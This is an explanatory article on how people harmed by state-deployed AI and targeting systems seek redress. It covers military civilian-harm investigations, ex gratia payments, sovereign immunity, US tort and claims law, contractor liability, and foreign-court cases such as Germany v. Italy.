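# Redress for harm caused by state-deployed AI systems: internal investigations, payments, watchdogs and courts

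## What redress means when the state is the one that caused the harm

Redress is what a person who has been harmed, or the family of someone who died, receives to put the harm right as far as possible. It can include an explanation, an apology, money and sometimes the punishment of whoever did it. People usually seek redress from a company by suing it. They often cannot sue a state because of sovereign immunity, the rule that nobody can sue a state without its consent, in its own courts or in another state's. Victims then depend mostly on procedures that the state runs. A commander may order an inquiry into his own side's air strike, a ministry may offer a payment, or an auditor who works for the department may write a report on what happened. These are examples of self-policing, meaning fact-finding or redress controlled by the institution or government that caused the harm. External redress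 comes from a body that the responsible government does not control, such as a court or an international claims commission.

Most of these procedures are older than the software that governments now use to help decide whom to bomb, whose benefit claim looks like fraud and who owes them money. When that software is wrong, or an official trusts it too much, the person harmed still has to use those procedures.

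### The kinds of system

A state-deployed AI system is software that a government uses to classify, rank, predict or recommend, in targeting or in public administration. In war the main use is AI-supported targeting, in which software finds, ranks or processes targets that a person then approves. Armed forces now use AI mostly to plan attacks, choose targets and assess results, according to *Deciding under algorithms* (2026), an analysis on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross. One example is a program that compares a person's daily habits with those of suspected fighters and proposes that person as a target if the two correlate. It comes from Blanchard and Bruun's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

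An autonomous weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets without human intervention once somebody switches it on. If it mistakes a civilian for a fighter, it attacks him unless something stops it, whereas a targeting program's mistake hurts nobody until a person accepts its output and acts on it. Blanchard and Bruun warn that this person may be a weak safeguard, because automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output over one's own judgement, can turn the human into a passive approver. The boundary between the two kinds of system is also not always sharp. The Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage, and an automatic mode, in which the system engages by itself, so an investigator may first have to find out which mode the crew had selected.

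In its *Frequently asked questions* on military AI, the ICRC interprets the law as holding humans, not machines, legally responsible for decisions to use force, whatever system they use. It also accepts that decision-support tools may help avoid or reduce civilian harm if people design and use them properly.

Outside war, governments use software to decide on benefits, taxes and debts, or to help officials decide. The software may calculate what a household should receive, pick claims for a fraud check, or issue a demand for repayment before any official has opened the file. People harmed by these systems have advantages that a villager hit by a foreign air strike lacks. They usually live in the state that harmed them, they can write to its offices in its own language, and the state can return money it wrongly took.

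Some of this software applies rules that people wrote, for instance that a benefit stops above a certain income, and some of it learns patterns from examples. Current debate about military AI is mainly about learning systems, though a weapon can be autonomous without containing any AI (some people count landmines). In public administration, both kinds of software have caused harm. Australia's Robodebt scheme spread a person's yearly income evenly over fortnights and raised welfare debts from the result, which needed no machine learning. The Dutch tax authority scored childcare-benefit claims for fraud risk with a model that learned from past cases.

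The difference matters to whoever investigates afterwards. An investigator can read a fixed rule and ask whether it was lawful, and a bad rule will have produced the same error in every case it was applied to. According to Blanchard and Bruun, systems that learn fail in ways that users can hardly predict or notice, sometimes until serious harm has occurred, and few methods exist for working out when and how they will fail. To investigate one, the investigator needs its training data and logs as well as the program. The victim usually cannot tell which sort of software was involved and wants the same things either way.

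### What a victim may seek

It helps to distinguish five forms of redress: the facts of what happened, an acknowledgement (which may go as far as an apology), money, punishment of those responsible, and changes that prevent a repeat. All five appear in the UN General Assembly's *Basic Principles and Guidelines on the Right to a Remedy and Reparation* (2006), which groups verified facts, a public apology and sanctions against those liable under one heading, "satisfaction". Its other headings are restitution, compensation, rehabilitation and guarantees of non-repetition. But the principles apply only to gross violations of human rights law and serious violations of the law of war, and they expressly add no new obligations for states.

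Much of the harm that states cause falls outside that scope. The law of war tolerates some civilian deaths, so long as the expected loss is not excessive relative to the military advantage. Simmons (2022), in *Amends and Reparations for Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict*, an issue brief for the Center for Civilians in Conflict (CIVIC), therefore separates reparations, which a state owes for breaking the law, from amends, which it may choose to offer even if it broke no law. Monetary amends usually take the form of an ex gratia payment, which a state gives as a favour without admitting fault or a legal duty to pay. No-fault compensation also requires no finding of blame, but it is due once harm and its cause are proved, so officials cannot grant or refuse it as a favour. Simmons argues that any amends should include at least acknowledgement. She also insists that a payment should never replace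 an investigation, because some victims and critics see such payments as "blood money" used to avoid more serious proceedings.

CIVIC asked 38 people in Somalia who identified themselves as victims of US air strikes what they would count as justice. Of these, 27 had lost a relative. The Intercept's *U.S. Has Never Apologized to Somali Drone Strike Victims* (2024) reports that many spoke of acknowledgement, apologies and money, in particular *diya*, the customary payment that settles disputes. A majority preferred payments to individuals over community projects. Relatives of ten people killed by a US drone strike in Kabul put punishment first. They told Gannon (2021), in *Afghan survivors of US drone strike*, that an apology was not enough and that they wanted Washington to find out who fired and punish those responsible. These samples are too small to rank what victims want, but they suggest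 that money alone may not be enough and that apologies matter to some victims.

A process can deliver one of the five without the others. The Netherlands spent more than 4.5 million dollars on reconstruction in Hawija, an Iraqi town where a Dutch air strike killed at least 85 civilians in 2015. The Dutch peace organisation PAX and Ashor, an Iraqi foundation, later held discussions with 28 survivors. According to PAX's *Community-level responses to harm* (2025), none of them knew that the Dutch government had paid for the work, or meant it as compensation, until Dutch journalists came to report on it in 2023. The government had admitted responsibility in 2019 and written to its own parliament about the projects. The survivors wanted an apology in person, payment in proportion to each family's loss, and medical and psychological care. Many of the people harmed by the strike no longer lived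 in Hawija when rebuilding began.

### From a commander's inquiry to a foreign court

The available mechanisms differ in how far the responsible government controls them. The most internal is a military's inquiry into its own operations. *In the U.S. Strike on an Iranian School*, a Just Security article by two researchers who studied more than 200 such inquiries, describes the American procedure. When a report of civilian harm reaches the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since September 2025), staff first check whether US forces were operating at that place and time and whether the report duplicates another. If the report passes these checks, it goes to a civilian harm assessment, a first-level inquiry into whether the operation more likely than not harmed civilians. Many cases end there. In some, a commander orders a command investigation, a fuller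 inquiry with interviews and sworn statements, which the Army calls a 15-6 after its regulation. The investigating officer can recommend payments, discipline or new procedures. The investigation is administrative, so evidence of a crime should go immediately to criminal investigators.

Ex gratia payments belong near the same end, since the government decides whether to pay, whom to pay and how much. An inspector general, an official inside a government body who audits and investigates it and makes recommendations, is a little further from that end. An ombudsman is further still, as a public official, usually answerable to parliament, who examines complaints about government and recommends remedies.

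Even the responsible state's own courts count as external where ministers do not control the judges, although that state's law determines which cases they may hear. The most external bodies are the courts of other countries, international courts, and claims commissions, which states create by agreement to decide large numbers of claims. Some external bodies, such as the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran, only establish facts.

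A mechanism's independence is a poor guide to what it can accomplish. An ombudsman may be independent of the ministry but unable to make it pay compensation, while a commander with no independence can discipline a soldier and change a procedure within days.

### Five tests of credibility

Five questions, then, bear on whether a victim has reason to trust a mechanism, wherever on the line it stands.

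1. *Can the victim start the process?* If only the institution can open a case, it will tend to open those it already knows about. Simmons points out that victims often cannot tell whether the harm they suffered was lawful, and in a coalition they may not know whose aircraft it was, so a procedure that makes them establish this first will turn most of them away. The existence of a form proves little. One Somali family told The Intercept that it had tried for six years to reach the US government, including through an online portal of US Africa Command, without any response.
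2. *Is the decider independent?* A person whose colleagues, superiors or career may suffer from a finding has a reason to avoid it, even without bad faith. The Pentagon's instruction on civilian harm bars a unit that took direct part in an incident from assessing it, unless the command's specialist cell does the work. It makes no such demand of command investigations, as the two researchers note in Just Security.
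3. *Can it get the evidence?* The military holds the strike video, the intelligence file and any record of what the software displayed. Neighbours and survivors know who was in the house. An inquiry with access to only one of these will miss things that the other would have settled.
4. *Can it order a remedy?* A recommendation leaves the decision with the institution that receives it. If nobody has to pay, apologise or change anything, a family can win every argument and still be left with the hospital bills.
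5. *Does it publish its findings?* Publication tells the family what happened and lets outsiders check the reasoning. It also gives other units something to learn from. The researchers could study those 200 or so command investigations only because requests under the US Freedom of Information Act had got them released.

Doing well on one test does not make up for failing another. An independent commission that cannot see the target file, for example, may have to report that it could not establish why the strike took place.

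### The case for self-policing

The third test provides the best argument for letting a state investigate itself. Much of the evidence about an air strike is classified. A government that would never give it to a foreign judge, or perhaps to its own judges, can show it to an officer with the right clearance. That officer, or the specialists he calls on, will also know how the sensors, the weapons and the targeting procedure work. This matters more with AI-supported targeting, because the people who configured the software and fed it data work for the institution or are under contract to it.

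The internal route can also be faster. An armed force can start investigating while video and memories are fresh, before any outsider has learned of the incident. It can also pay early. Simmons wants amends to come promptly and with few bureaucratic obstacles, and accepts that a state may offer them before anyone knows whether the attack was lawful, provided that the investigation continues. A court that awards compensation for breaches of law must first find a breach. If there was none, the family may get nothing, though its loss is the same. A voluntary scheme can reach people whom liability leaves out. Those people may be better served by a generous ministry than by a strict court, which critics of self-policing ought to take seriously.

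The military also has its own interest in finding out what went wrong. An army that bombs the wrong house has wasted the attack and made enemies, and it is likely to repeat the mistake if it never learns why it happened. The two researchers writing in Just Security include preventing further errors and keeping discipline among their reasons for thorough investigation. A commander can act on the lesson directly, while a foreign judge could at most order or urge him to. According to PAX, the Kabul strike led to an overhaul of American policy on civilian harm.

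### The institution as its own judge

The basic objection is the old one that nobody should be judge in his own cause. It applies even when officers are not covering for one another, though sometimes they may be. The two researchers found that the command environment, meaning the signals senior officers give about what they care about, can shape both the scope and the outcome of an investigation. One retired service member told them that it affects what a commander thinks is worth investigating in the first place. An honest officer can answer the questions in his appointment order well and still miss the one that mattered because the order did not include it.

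The objection also weakens the argument from evidence. In the files the researchers read, the military relied mainly on its own records, seldom interviewed survivors or visited the site, and was highly sceptical of reports from journalists and civil society groups. Some of those records were flawed or out of date, and in many instances so were the records behind the strike. Checking mistaken intelligence against itself will not reveal the error, so access to secret information helps only investigators who also consult other sources. One of the two researchers works for CIVIC, which campaigns on the subject, and the files came from a single regional command, so the finding might deserve slightly less weight. But a 2022 RAND Corporation study commissioned by the Pentagon also concluded that the department relied on incomplete data.

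Defenders of internal investigations can reply that the investigator can come from another part of the institution. The US Secretary of Defense, Pete Hegseth, said that a general from outside the responsible command would lead the inquiry into a strike on an Iranian school in February 2026, and the researchers agree that this meets their standard for the officer's independence. The appointment does less to address the command environment, since the general still belongs to the department Hegseth runs, and Hegseth had repeatedly stressed in public that the United States does not target civilians. As the researchers observe, an attack can break the law through recklessness even if nobody aimed at civilians.

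The military's interest in learning is also open to doubt, because it lasts only as long as its leaders share it. The Pentagon set out its reforms in an action plan in 2022 and a formal instruction in 2023, and in both it told investigators to weigh evidence from outside the military. But by the time of the school strike, it had made deep cuts to the staff who worked on civilian harm, both at its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence and across the regional commands.

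## How sovereign immunity closes the courts

Families who do not trust a military to investigate itself may consider suing. The bin Ali Jaber family of Yemen sued the United States, but the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, rejected their case in *Ahmed Salem bin Ali Jaber v. United States* (2017). The government had asked for dismissal before any trial, so the judges had to treat the family's allegations as true.

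Those allegations begin with Salem bin Ali Jaber, an imam who came to the village of Khashamir for a family wedding in August 2012 and preached there against al-Qaeda. Five days later three strangers asked to see him. He was afraid of them, so he took along Waleed, a relative and village policeman. As they talked near the strangers' car, four missiles from an American drone killed all five men. The family believes the strangers were the targets of a "signature strike", an attack on unidentified people because their behaviour fits a suspicious pattern. Nobody alleged that AI selected them, but a targeting program that compares people's daily habits makes the same kind of inference, and a family bombed on its recommendation would face the same law.

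The Yemeni government arranged for the families to receive the equivalent of about $55,000. Later, a Yemeni security official offered $100,000 in US dollars and said it came from the United States, but he retracted that claim when a relative asked him to put it in writing. When the family went to court, it sought no damages, only a declaration that the strike had been illegal.

### The Tort Claims Act and its exceptions

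For most of American history, people injured by a federal employee could get money only if Congress passed a private bill for them. Since 1946, the Federal Tort Claims Act has let people sue the United States for negligence and some other wrongs by its employees, much as they could sue a private employer. The government paid out about $525 million under the Act in fiscal 2022, according to *The Federal Tort Claims Act (FTCA)*, a Congressional Research Service overview (Contino and Kuersten, 2023). One court upheld an award of more than $100 million to men wrongly imprisoned through FBI misconduct. But the Act has exceptions, and three of those listed in the U.S. Code's *§ 2680. Exceptions* would each defeat a claim by the bin Ali Jabers.

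The simplest exception excludes "any claim arising in a foreign country". The Supreme Court has held that a claim arises where the injury happened, even if the mistake was made elsewhere. Contino and Kuersten give the example of a family whom Air Force officials in California allowed to move to a base in Spain with poor medical facilities. The mother gave birth prematurely there, and her daughter was injured. The family could not sue over the decision made in California, because the injury happened in Spain. Likewise, if an analyst in Virginia mislabels a building in Yemen and a missile destroys it, the claim arises in Yemen. The same would apply to a software error.

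A second exception covers "combatant activities" in time of war. Courts have not required a declared war. One applied the exception to the 1991 Gulf War, in a case where a sergeant argued that toxins and army medication had caused his child's birth defects. Lawyers could dispute whether a lone drone strike far from any battlefield happens in "time of war", but winning that argument would not help a foreign family, because the foreign-country exception would still apply.

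The third exception protects discretionary functions, even when an official abuses the discretion. Courts ask whether the employee had a choice, and then whether it was the kind of choice that involves policy. The exception does not cover an officer who ignores a binding instruction to check a list of protected sites, but it probably covers one who decides how much confidence to place in a program's recommendation.

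The first two exceptions do not apply to Americans harmed by software at home, but the third may, and there are others. The Act does not cover an official who takes due care in applying a regulation, even if the regulation is invalid, so the government may not be liable for a program that correctly applies an unlawful rule. It also does not cover most claims about the assessment or collection of taxes. A family wrongly flagged by a tax-fraud model like the Dutch one could contest the bill, but it would have great difficulty recovering other losses, such as the cost of losing its home in the meantime.

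Suing the officials personally does not help much. When the bin Ali Jabers named individual defendants, the government used the Westfall Act to replace them with the United States on most of the claims. That left the claims under the Torture Victim Protection Act, which the trial judge thought did not allow suits against American officials.

### The Foreign Claims Act

Congress passed the Foreign Claims Act to compensate foreigners whom American forces harm abroad. Under the Act, a military department may appoint commissions of its own officers or employees to settle claims for death, injury and damaged property. A commission can pay up to $100,000, and the department can refer any larger amount it finds deserved to the Treasury. Claimants have two years to apply and must usually accept the payment as full settlement. If a claimant's country is at war with the United States, or allied to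 one that is, the commission or the local commander must also find that the claimant is friendly to the United States. The military thus decides claims against itself, but victims can start the process, which many cannot do with a military investigation.

The Foreign Claims Act excludes harm that results "directly or indirectly" from American forces in combat. A family can claim if an army truck on a supply run hits their car, but not if a missile does. However, commissions may pay for an accident or malfunction of an aircraft, or of the weapons it carries, while it is preparing for a combat mission, flying to it or returning from it. If a drone's navigation software fails on the way home and the drone falls on a house, the owner has a claim. The owner has none if the drone works properly but destroys the house because a program wrongly identified the people inside. The U.S. Code also excludes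 combat from the agreements the United States has with some countries to share the cost of claims. Victims of combat are left with ex gratia payments.

### When judges decline to decide

The bin Ali Jabers lost because the judges held that their case raised a "political question", not because of any of these exceptions. A political question is one that the US Constitution leaves to the president and Congress. The doctrine goes back at least to the early nineteenth century. In *Baker v. Carr* (1962) the Supreme Court listed six signs of such a question, any one of which is enough. For example, the Constitution may commit the issue to another branch, or judges may have no workable standard for deciding it.

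The main precedent on strikes is the D.C. Circuit's *El-Shifa Pharmaceutical Industries Company v. United States* (2010). In August 1998, after al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies, the United States fired missiles at a factory in Sudan that President Clinton linked to Osama bin Laden and to chemical weapons. The owner said the factory made more than half of the medicines used in Sudan. The CIA refused his request for compensation, the Court of Federal Claims dismissed his $50 million claim for the taking of his property, and a bill in Congress to compensate the victims died in committee. When he sued for $50 million under the Tort Claims Act, the trial judge held that sovereign immunity barred the whole case.

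On appeal he dropped the demand for money. He asked for a declaration that the United States had broken international law by not compensating him for an attack that was "mistaken and not justified", and for a retraction of the statements linking him to terrorism. The full court rejected both requests. The majority reasoned that judges may decide whether the government had legal authority to act, but not whether a military action was wise. To find the attack mistaken, they would have to work out what the president would have done with better information, and they had no standard for how sure a president must be of his intelligence. The majority took no position on whether the attack had been justified.

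Seven years later a panel of the same court said it could hardly imagine a precedent more directly against the bin Ali Jabers. They had pleaded breaches of law, but to decide their claims the judges would have had to assess whether an urgent military purpose justified the strike and whether the risk to bystanders was excessive. In *The DC Circuit Refuses to Adjudicate TVPA Claim*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, Loeb (2017) agreed that the ruling followed precedent but thought it improper for the court to refuse the claim. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in November 2017.

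The distinction between wisdom and legality seems less clear than the court suggested. A claim that an attack broke the law of war's limit on civilian deaths will nearly always raise questions of military judgement. If courts cannot consider those questions, they are left mostly to decide whether the president had power to use force at all, which is not what a bereaved family is asking. The majority in *El-Shifa* also held that Congress cannot solve this by passing a law telling courts to hear political questions. A scheme that depended only on whether an American weapon had caused the death might avoid the difficulty, since no judge would have to decide whether the strike was right.

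### State secrets

If a case did get past all this, the government could still keep the evidence out. The state secrets privilege allows it to withhold material whose disclosure would endanger national security, and a case that cannot go on without that material ends. The modern rule comes from *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), in which three widows sued over the crash of a bomber that was testing secret equipment and asked for the Air Force's accident report. The Supreme Court upheld the Air Force's refusal without reading the report. About half a century later, a victim's daughter found a declassified copy, which described poor maintenance. The families argued that it contained no secrets worth protecting, but judges declined to reopen the case.

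The accident report in *Reynolds* came from an internal investigation, the kind of process that is supposed to make up for the lack of a lawsuit. AI-supported targeting would involve more secrets, including the sensor feeds, the list of targets, the software's settings and perhaps its error rate. Judge Janice Rogers Brown, who wrote the court's opinion in *bin Ali Jaber*, also wrote a separate opinion naming the state secrets privilege as one of the doctrines that leave American judges with no part to play in such cases.

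### Suing the company that built the system

The family might sue the supplier, since a private company has no sovereign immunity of its own and the Tort Claims Act's exceptions do not apply directly to contractors. But in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court gave contractors a defence. A Marine pilot had drowned after a helicopter crash, and his father sued the manufacturer because the escape hatch opened outward, as the government's contract required. The Court reasoned that nobody could sue the government for choosing that design, so letting people sue the company for supplying it would defeat the purpose of the government's immunity.

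The defence applies only if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the supplier warned the government of dangers that the supplier knew about and the government did not. It generally does not protect a company that sells a stock model, or one whose contract did not specify the feature that caused the harm. In the Court's example, the government orders an air conditioner with a certain cooling capacity and leaves the construction to the manufacturer, who can then meet both the contract and ordinary safety law.

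Lower courts then went further. In *Saleh v. Titan* (2009), Iraqis who said they had been abused at Abu Ghraib prison sued the companies that supplied interpreters and interrogators. The D.C. Circuit dismissed the claims. It held that state law (the usual source of American injury law) cannot apply to a contractor integrated into combat activities under the military's command, because Congress had wanted to keep such law off the battlefield. The court saw a conflict in applying that law to combat at all, whatever the contractor had been told to do. Merrick Garland, then a judge on the court, dissented. He thought the contract resembled the one for the air conditioner and that nobody had required the contractors to do what state law forbids.

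Garland's view prevailed in the Supreme Court's *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026), decided on 22 April by six votes to three. Fluor, a military contractor, was responsible for supervising Ahmad Nayeb, an Afghan who worked at the American base at Bagram. In 2016 Nayeb, a Taliban operative, built a bomb on the base, partly with tools he did not need for his job, and detonated it when a young soldier, Winston Hencely, challenged him. The blast left Hencely permanently disabled. He could not sue the government, so he sued Fluor for negligence, and the lower courts threw the case out under the rule from *Saleh*. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the majority, held that the conflict with federal interests arises only when the contractor is sued for something the military ordered or authorised, whereas Fluor was accused of breaking its instructions. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme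 Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026) concludes that the decision also displaces the D.C. Circuit's rule.

*Hencely* did not involve AI, and it was brought by an American soldier, so applying it to AI suppliers is partly guesswork. A company looks like the seller of a stock product if it sells the military much the same model it sells to everyone else, or if its contract requires a result, such as a given rate of correctly identified vehicles, but does not say what data to train on. In a system that learns from examples, the fault that kills someone will often be a feature nobody specified, which makes the first condition in *Boyle* hard to meet. The third condition gives suppliers a reason to tell the military about known failures.

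The supplier's best defence is probably that an officer approved the target. The company can then say that the strike was the military's own decision, and *Hencely* leaves such decisions protected. A claim that the company concealed a known error rate is more likely to succeed than a claim that the officer should not have relied on the program. Even the stronger claim may be blocked by the political question doctrine, which *Hencely* did not change, or by the state secrets privilege, which the government can invoke in a dispute between private parties. In 2010 a federal appeals court in California relied on that privilege to dismiss a suit by five men who accused a Boeing subsidiary of planning the CIA flights that took them to be tortured.

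Hencely also had access to the report of the Army's investigation into the bombing, which found Fluor primarily responsible. A foreign family will seldom have anything like it. Such reports may also be biased, since an army that cannot be sued has an interest in blaming a contractor that can be. Fluor has said it will argue that the military was at fault for letting a former Taliban member onto the base. Justice Samuel Alito pointed out in his dissent that, if South Carolina law applies, Fluor might have to pay all of Hencely's compensation even if the military was also negligent.

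Congress could restore the protection by statute, which the Congressional Research Service lists among the options. Contractors can also raise their prices, and Bloomberg Law expected them to reconsider both risk and pricing in *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026). The Congressional Research Service notes in *Tort Suits Against Federal Contractors* (2014) that the government has sometimes agreed to cover a contractor's liabilities, in which case the public pays for the harm.

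### Another country's courts

Sovereign immunity also applies if the family sues the United States at home in Yemen. Most countries now let people sue a foreign state over its commercial dealings, such as a ministry's failure to pay a supplier for cement. But sovereign acts remain immune, and military operations are the standard example.

Italian courts tried to make an exception to state immunity for the worst crimes. In 1944 German forces deported Luigi Ferrini, an Italian, to forced labour in the German arms industry, and in 2004 Italy's highest civil court allowed him to sue Germany. Other claimants followed, and Italian courts also let Greek claimants enforce a judgment over the massacre at Distomo, where German troops had killed more than two hundred villagers. Germany did not deny that these were crimes, but it complained to the International Court of Justice, the UN court that settles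 disputes between states, that Italy had violated its immunity. In *Germany v. Italy* (2012) the court agreed, by twelve votes to three on the main point.

Italy had argued that the harm was done partly on its own soil, and that many countries deny immunity for injuries on their territory. The judges found that this practice did not extend to the acts of a foreign state's armed forces during an armed conflict. Italy also argued that a rule as basic as the ban on war crimes must override immunity. The judges answered that the two do not conflict, because immunity settles only whether a particular court may hear the case and does not make the conduct lawful. Italy's last argument was that its courts were the victims' last resort. The judges found no state practice that made immunity depend on whether victims had another remedy. They did express surprise and regret that Germany had refused compensation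 to one group of victims, and suggested that the two governments negotiate. Judge Abdulqawi Yusuf, dissenting, would have lifted immunity where there was no other way to obtain redress.

The second answer is logically consistent, but it depends on responsibility being enforceable somewhere else. Italy's Constitutional Court did not accept it, and held in 2014 that Italian judges could not apply the ruling where doing so would leave victims of war crimes without access to any court. In 2022 Italy set up a fund to compensate victims of German war crimes with Italian public money. A Yemeni court could perhaps argue that a single drone strike was not part of an armed conflict and so fell outside the ruling. Any judgment would still be hard to collect, because government property abroad has its own immunity.

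### A debt owed between states

Article 3 of the Fourth Hague Convention of 1907 requires a warring state that breaks the rules on land warfare to pay compensation "if the case demands", and makes it responsible for everything its armed forces do. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions repeats the duty to pay. Neither text specifies who should be paid or which court could hear their claim.

Governments and most courts have read the duty as one that states owe each other. Treaties of that period were agreements between governments, and a wrong to a citizen counted as a wrong to his state, which could decide whether to raise it. On this reading, the United States would owe Yemen any compensation for Khashamir. The family would depend on a government that may need American help, or that approved of the strikes. Governments also give up such claims. Italy renounced most of its claims against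 Germany in the peace treaty of 1947, and in 1961 it accepted forty million marks in a settlement that did not cover everyone. In *Goldstar (Panama) v. United States* (1992), an American appeals court refused to let businesses looted after the 1989 invasion of Panama rely on Article 3, because the treaty gave private parties no right to sue without further legislation.

The Dutch lawyer Frits Kalshoven made a reasonable case that the delegates of 1907 meant individuals to have a claim, since the drafting record shows that the original German proposal mentioned compensating injured persons. In 2012 the International Court of Justice left open whether they have one. Even if they do, immunity would still keep most claimants out of court, and the duty to compensate covers only unlawful attacks.

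### The reasons for immunity and the replies

The first justification is the separation of powers. The argument is that voters can remove a president who bombs the wrong people but cannot remove a judge, who also knows little about war. The people being bombed, however, have no vote. Judge Brown accepted that precedent bound her, but she asked, "if judges will not check this outsized power, then who will?" She called congressional oversight a joke and found pitifully little oversight within the executive. She also thought that *El-Shifa* made sense for a single response to a single threat, but much less for a standard procedure repeated hundreds or thousands of times. That objection applies even more strongly to software, which uses the same method on every case it is given. Judges' incompetence in military matters is also less obvious than they claim. *Hencely* cites an 1804 Supreme Court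 decision that held a navy captain liable for seizing a Danish ship on orders that went beyond the law, and an 1852 decision that upheld damages against a colonel who took a merchant's goods in the Mexican War.

A stronger reason for immunity is that a commander who worries about lawsuits may hesitate in combat when delay could get people killed. Defenders of liability reply that the state would pay, not the commander, much as it does under the Tort Claims Act. But as Alito pointed out in his dissent, officers would still have to hand over documents and face cross-examination about their choices, perhaps in the middle of another campaign. This worry seems much weaker when nobody decided in a hurry. Someone in an office may have chosen a program's error threshold, or the list of buildings it treats as military, months before the strike.

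Supporters of immunity between states argue that equals do not judge one another. They also argue that if Yemen's courts could try the United States, American courts could try Yemen, and that this would produce more hostility than justice. Governments are less committed to this principle when their own citizens are the victims. The United States, for example, lets Americans sue countries it has listed as sponsors of terrorism.

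The last reason is public money. Treasuries fear unlimited claims, which is reasonable in wars with thousands of dead but less so for the drone campaign. In 2016 the Obama administration reported that 473 strikes outside areas of active hostilities had killed between 64 and 116 non-combatants in seven years, and Brown noted that even the government admitted the number might be closer to 900. At $100,000 for each death, the most a commission can pay on its own under the Foreign Claims Act, 900 deaths would have cost $90 million, about a sixth of what the United States paid under the Tort Claims Act in fiscal 2022 alone.

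## How a military investigates its own strikes

If no court will hear a case about a strike, the main source of official facts is the armed force that carried it out. In the United States, the procedure for establishing those facts is public. The Department of Defense's *DoDI 3000.17* (2023), a department-wide instruction, sets it out for every American operation, including secret ones. The Department of War's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* for 2025 describes the procedure and lists the results.

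It is harder to find out how well the military follows such rules, because it seldom publishes its investigation files, but researchers and journalists have obtained many of them. For *In Search of Answers* (2020), the Center for Civilians in Conflict (CIVIC) and Columbia Law School's Human Rights Institute read 228 investigations of incidents in Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria between 2002 and 2015, and interviewed officers, officials and civil society experts. The findings on command environment described earlier come from this study.

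Azmat Khan of The New York Times obtained a later set of 1,311 assessments, out of at least 2,866, through requests and lawsuits. They covered strikes in Iraq and Syria between September 2014 and January 2018. Her December 2021 articles, reprinted on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page, compare the files with what she found on the ground at about a hundred sites. The military had accepted 216 of the 1,311 reports as credible, or about one in six.

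The RAND researchers, whose study Congress had required, had the best access. *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures* (McNerney, Tarini and colleagues, 2022) drew on more than 80 interviews and a random sample from more than 3,000 internal documents. The Pentagon reviewed the text for security before release, and some of the material remains unpublished. The Times also quotes one of the RAND researchers, Larry Lewis, as a critic, so the studies are not wholly independent of one another.

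All of this research covers work done before the 2023 instruction, so it is good evidence of the faults the instruction was meant to correct but weaker evidence of how the military investigates now.

### A report arrives

Some reports of civilian harm come from inside the force, for instance when a pilot or an analyst sees a civilian in the rubble. Every unit working for a regional command must pass these reports to the command's civilian harm assessment cell, a specialist staff that also collects reports from journalists, aid groups, local officials and social media.

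The military needs outside reports more than a count of incidents would suggest. McNerney and colleagues cite a 2018 review by the Joint Staff, the Pentagon's senior military staff, of 191 credible incidents in the war against Islamic State (ISIS). American military sources had helped identify all but 23. Yet outside reports accounted for 58 per cent of the civilian casualties that the Pentagon identified from 2015 to 2017. This is because the military is good at noticing a few people hurt in the open or in a vehicle but often misses families inside a building, where far more people die at once.

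People buried under a roof by a strike depend on someone outside the military to report the harm, and that person has to know where to report it. *Why the US Military Needs to Rethink How It Investigates Civilian Harm* (Just Security, 2020) quotes Rahat Gul, an Afghan whose son died in a strike on pine-nut farmers: "We wouldn't even know where and how to file an official complaint." US Africa Command has since opened an online reporting portal. In 2025 it acted on six reports, two sent through the portal by civil society groups and four that it found in open sources. By that account, none came directly from a bereaved relative.

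The 2023 instruction ordered the Army to build a data platform through which anyone could submit information. The DoW Inspector General (2026) found that parts of the department had not fully carried out the wider reforms, but that in February 2025 the platform was on track to open that October. The Pentagon then stopped work on the platform, according to The Intercept's *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026). In 2026 the monitoring group Airwars tried to send evidence from Venezuela to US Southern Command and learned that the command had no way to receive it.

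To go further, a report needs a date, a time, a specific place, some sign that people were killed or injured, and some sign that American forces may have been responsible. If any of this is missing, the cell should go back to the source where practicable. The Times found that about a quarter of the military's rejections were for missing details such as a specific location or a 48-hour window. Someone digging relatives out of a house may not have noted the time, and may not know how an American map labels the neighbourhood.

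Strikes that damage only property get less attention. The regional commander decides which kinds of damaged building to assess, so a family that loses its home but no relatives may never get an assessment.

### Looking for a matching strike

The cell can do the initial review itself, checking for duplicates and a matching American operation, or the commander can assign it to another unit. Nobody directly involved in the event may take part. If the reviewers find no American operation that could have caused the harm, they may recommend stopping, and the commander or a delegate decides whether to do so.

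More than half of the rejections in Khan's files happened at this point. Sometimes the military could find no strike in the area, and sometimes it found too many possible strikes and had too little detail to choose between them. Perversely, this second problem makes a true report harder to confirm the more heavily the area has been bombed.

The first reason depends on accurate logs, and the logs were often unreliable. People entered some strikes by hand. The cell did not always know which unit to ask for information, and some of its staff could not access the classified network that held the official damage assessments. After the command replaced the system that stored strike video, one official had to fly to another country to get a hard copy of the database. One American operator told McNerney and colleagues that data was definitely missing but could not say how much. The Times found that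 the coalition often knew its logs were flawed.

Reviewers can also look in the wrong place. In January 2017, social media posts reported that a strike had hit a funeral in west Mosul. The officer handling the case searched for strikes around the nearest cemetery, found none and closed the case for lack of information. The family was receiving mourners at home, as is customary, and a video posted with the reports showed the entrance to the house. The Times established that 11 people had died there.

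The military's check is still useful because people on the ground often cannot tell who hit them, and only the military can look up its own flights. Several air forces bombed Iraq and Syria, and Iraqi and Syrian forces fired artillery, so some of the reports the military rejected must have concerned another force's weapons. The number it rejected wrongly is unknown. Khan visited about three dozen sites from cases that the military had rejected or not yet assessed, but these were not a random sample of the nearly 1,100 reports it had not accepted.

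### More likely than not

A report that passes the initial review goes to a civilian harm assessment, which the commander's cell or another uninvolved unit also conducts. The assessors are supposed to consider all reasonably available information, including strike video, intelligence, news reports and witnesses, and decide whether American operations "more likely than not" harmed civilians.

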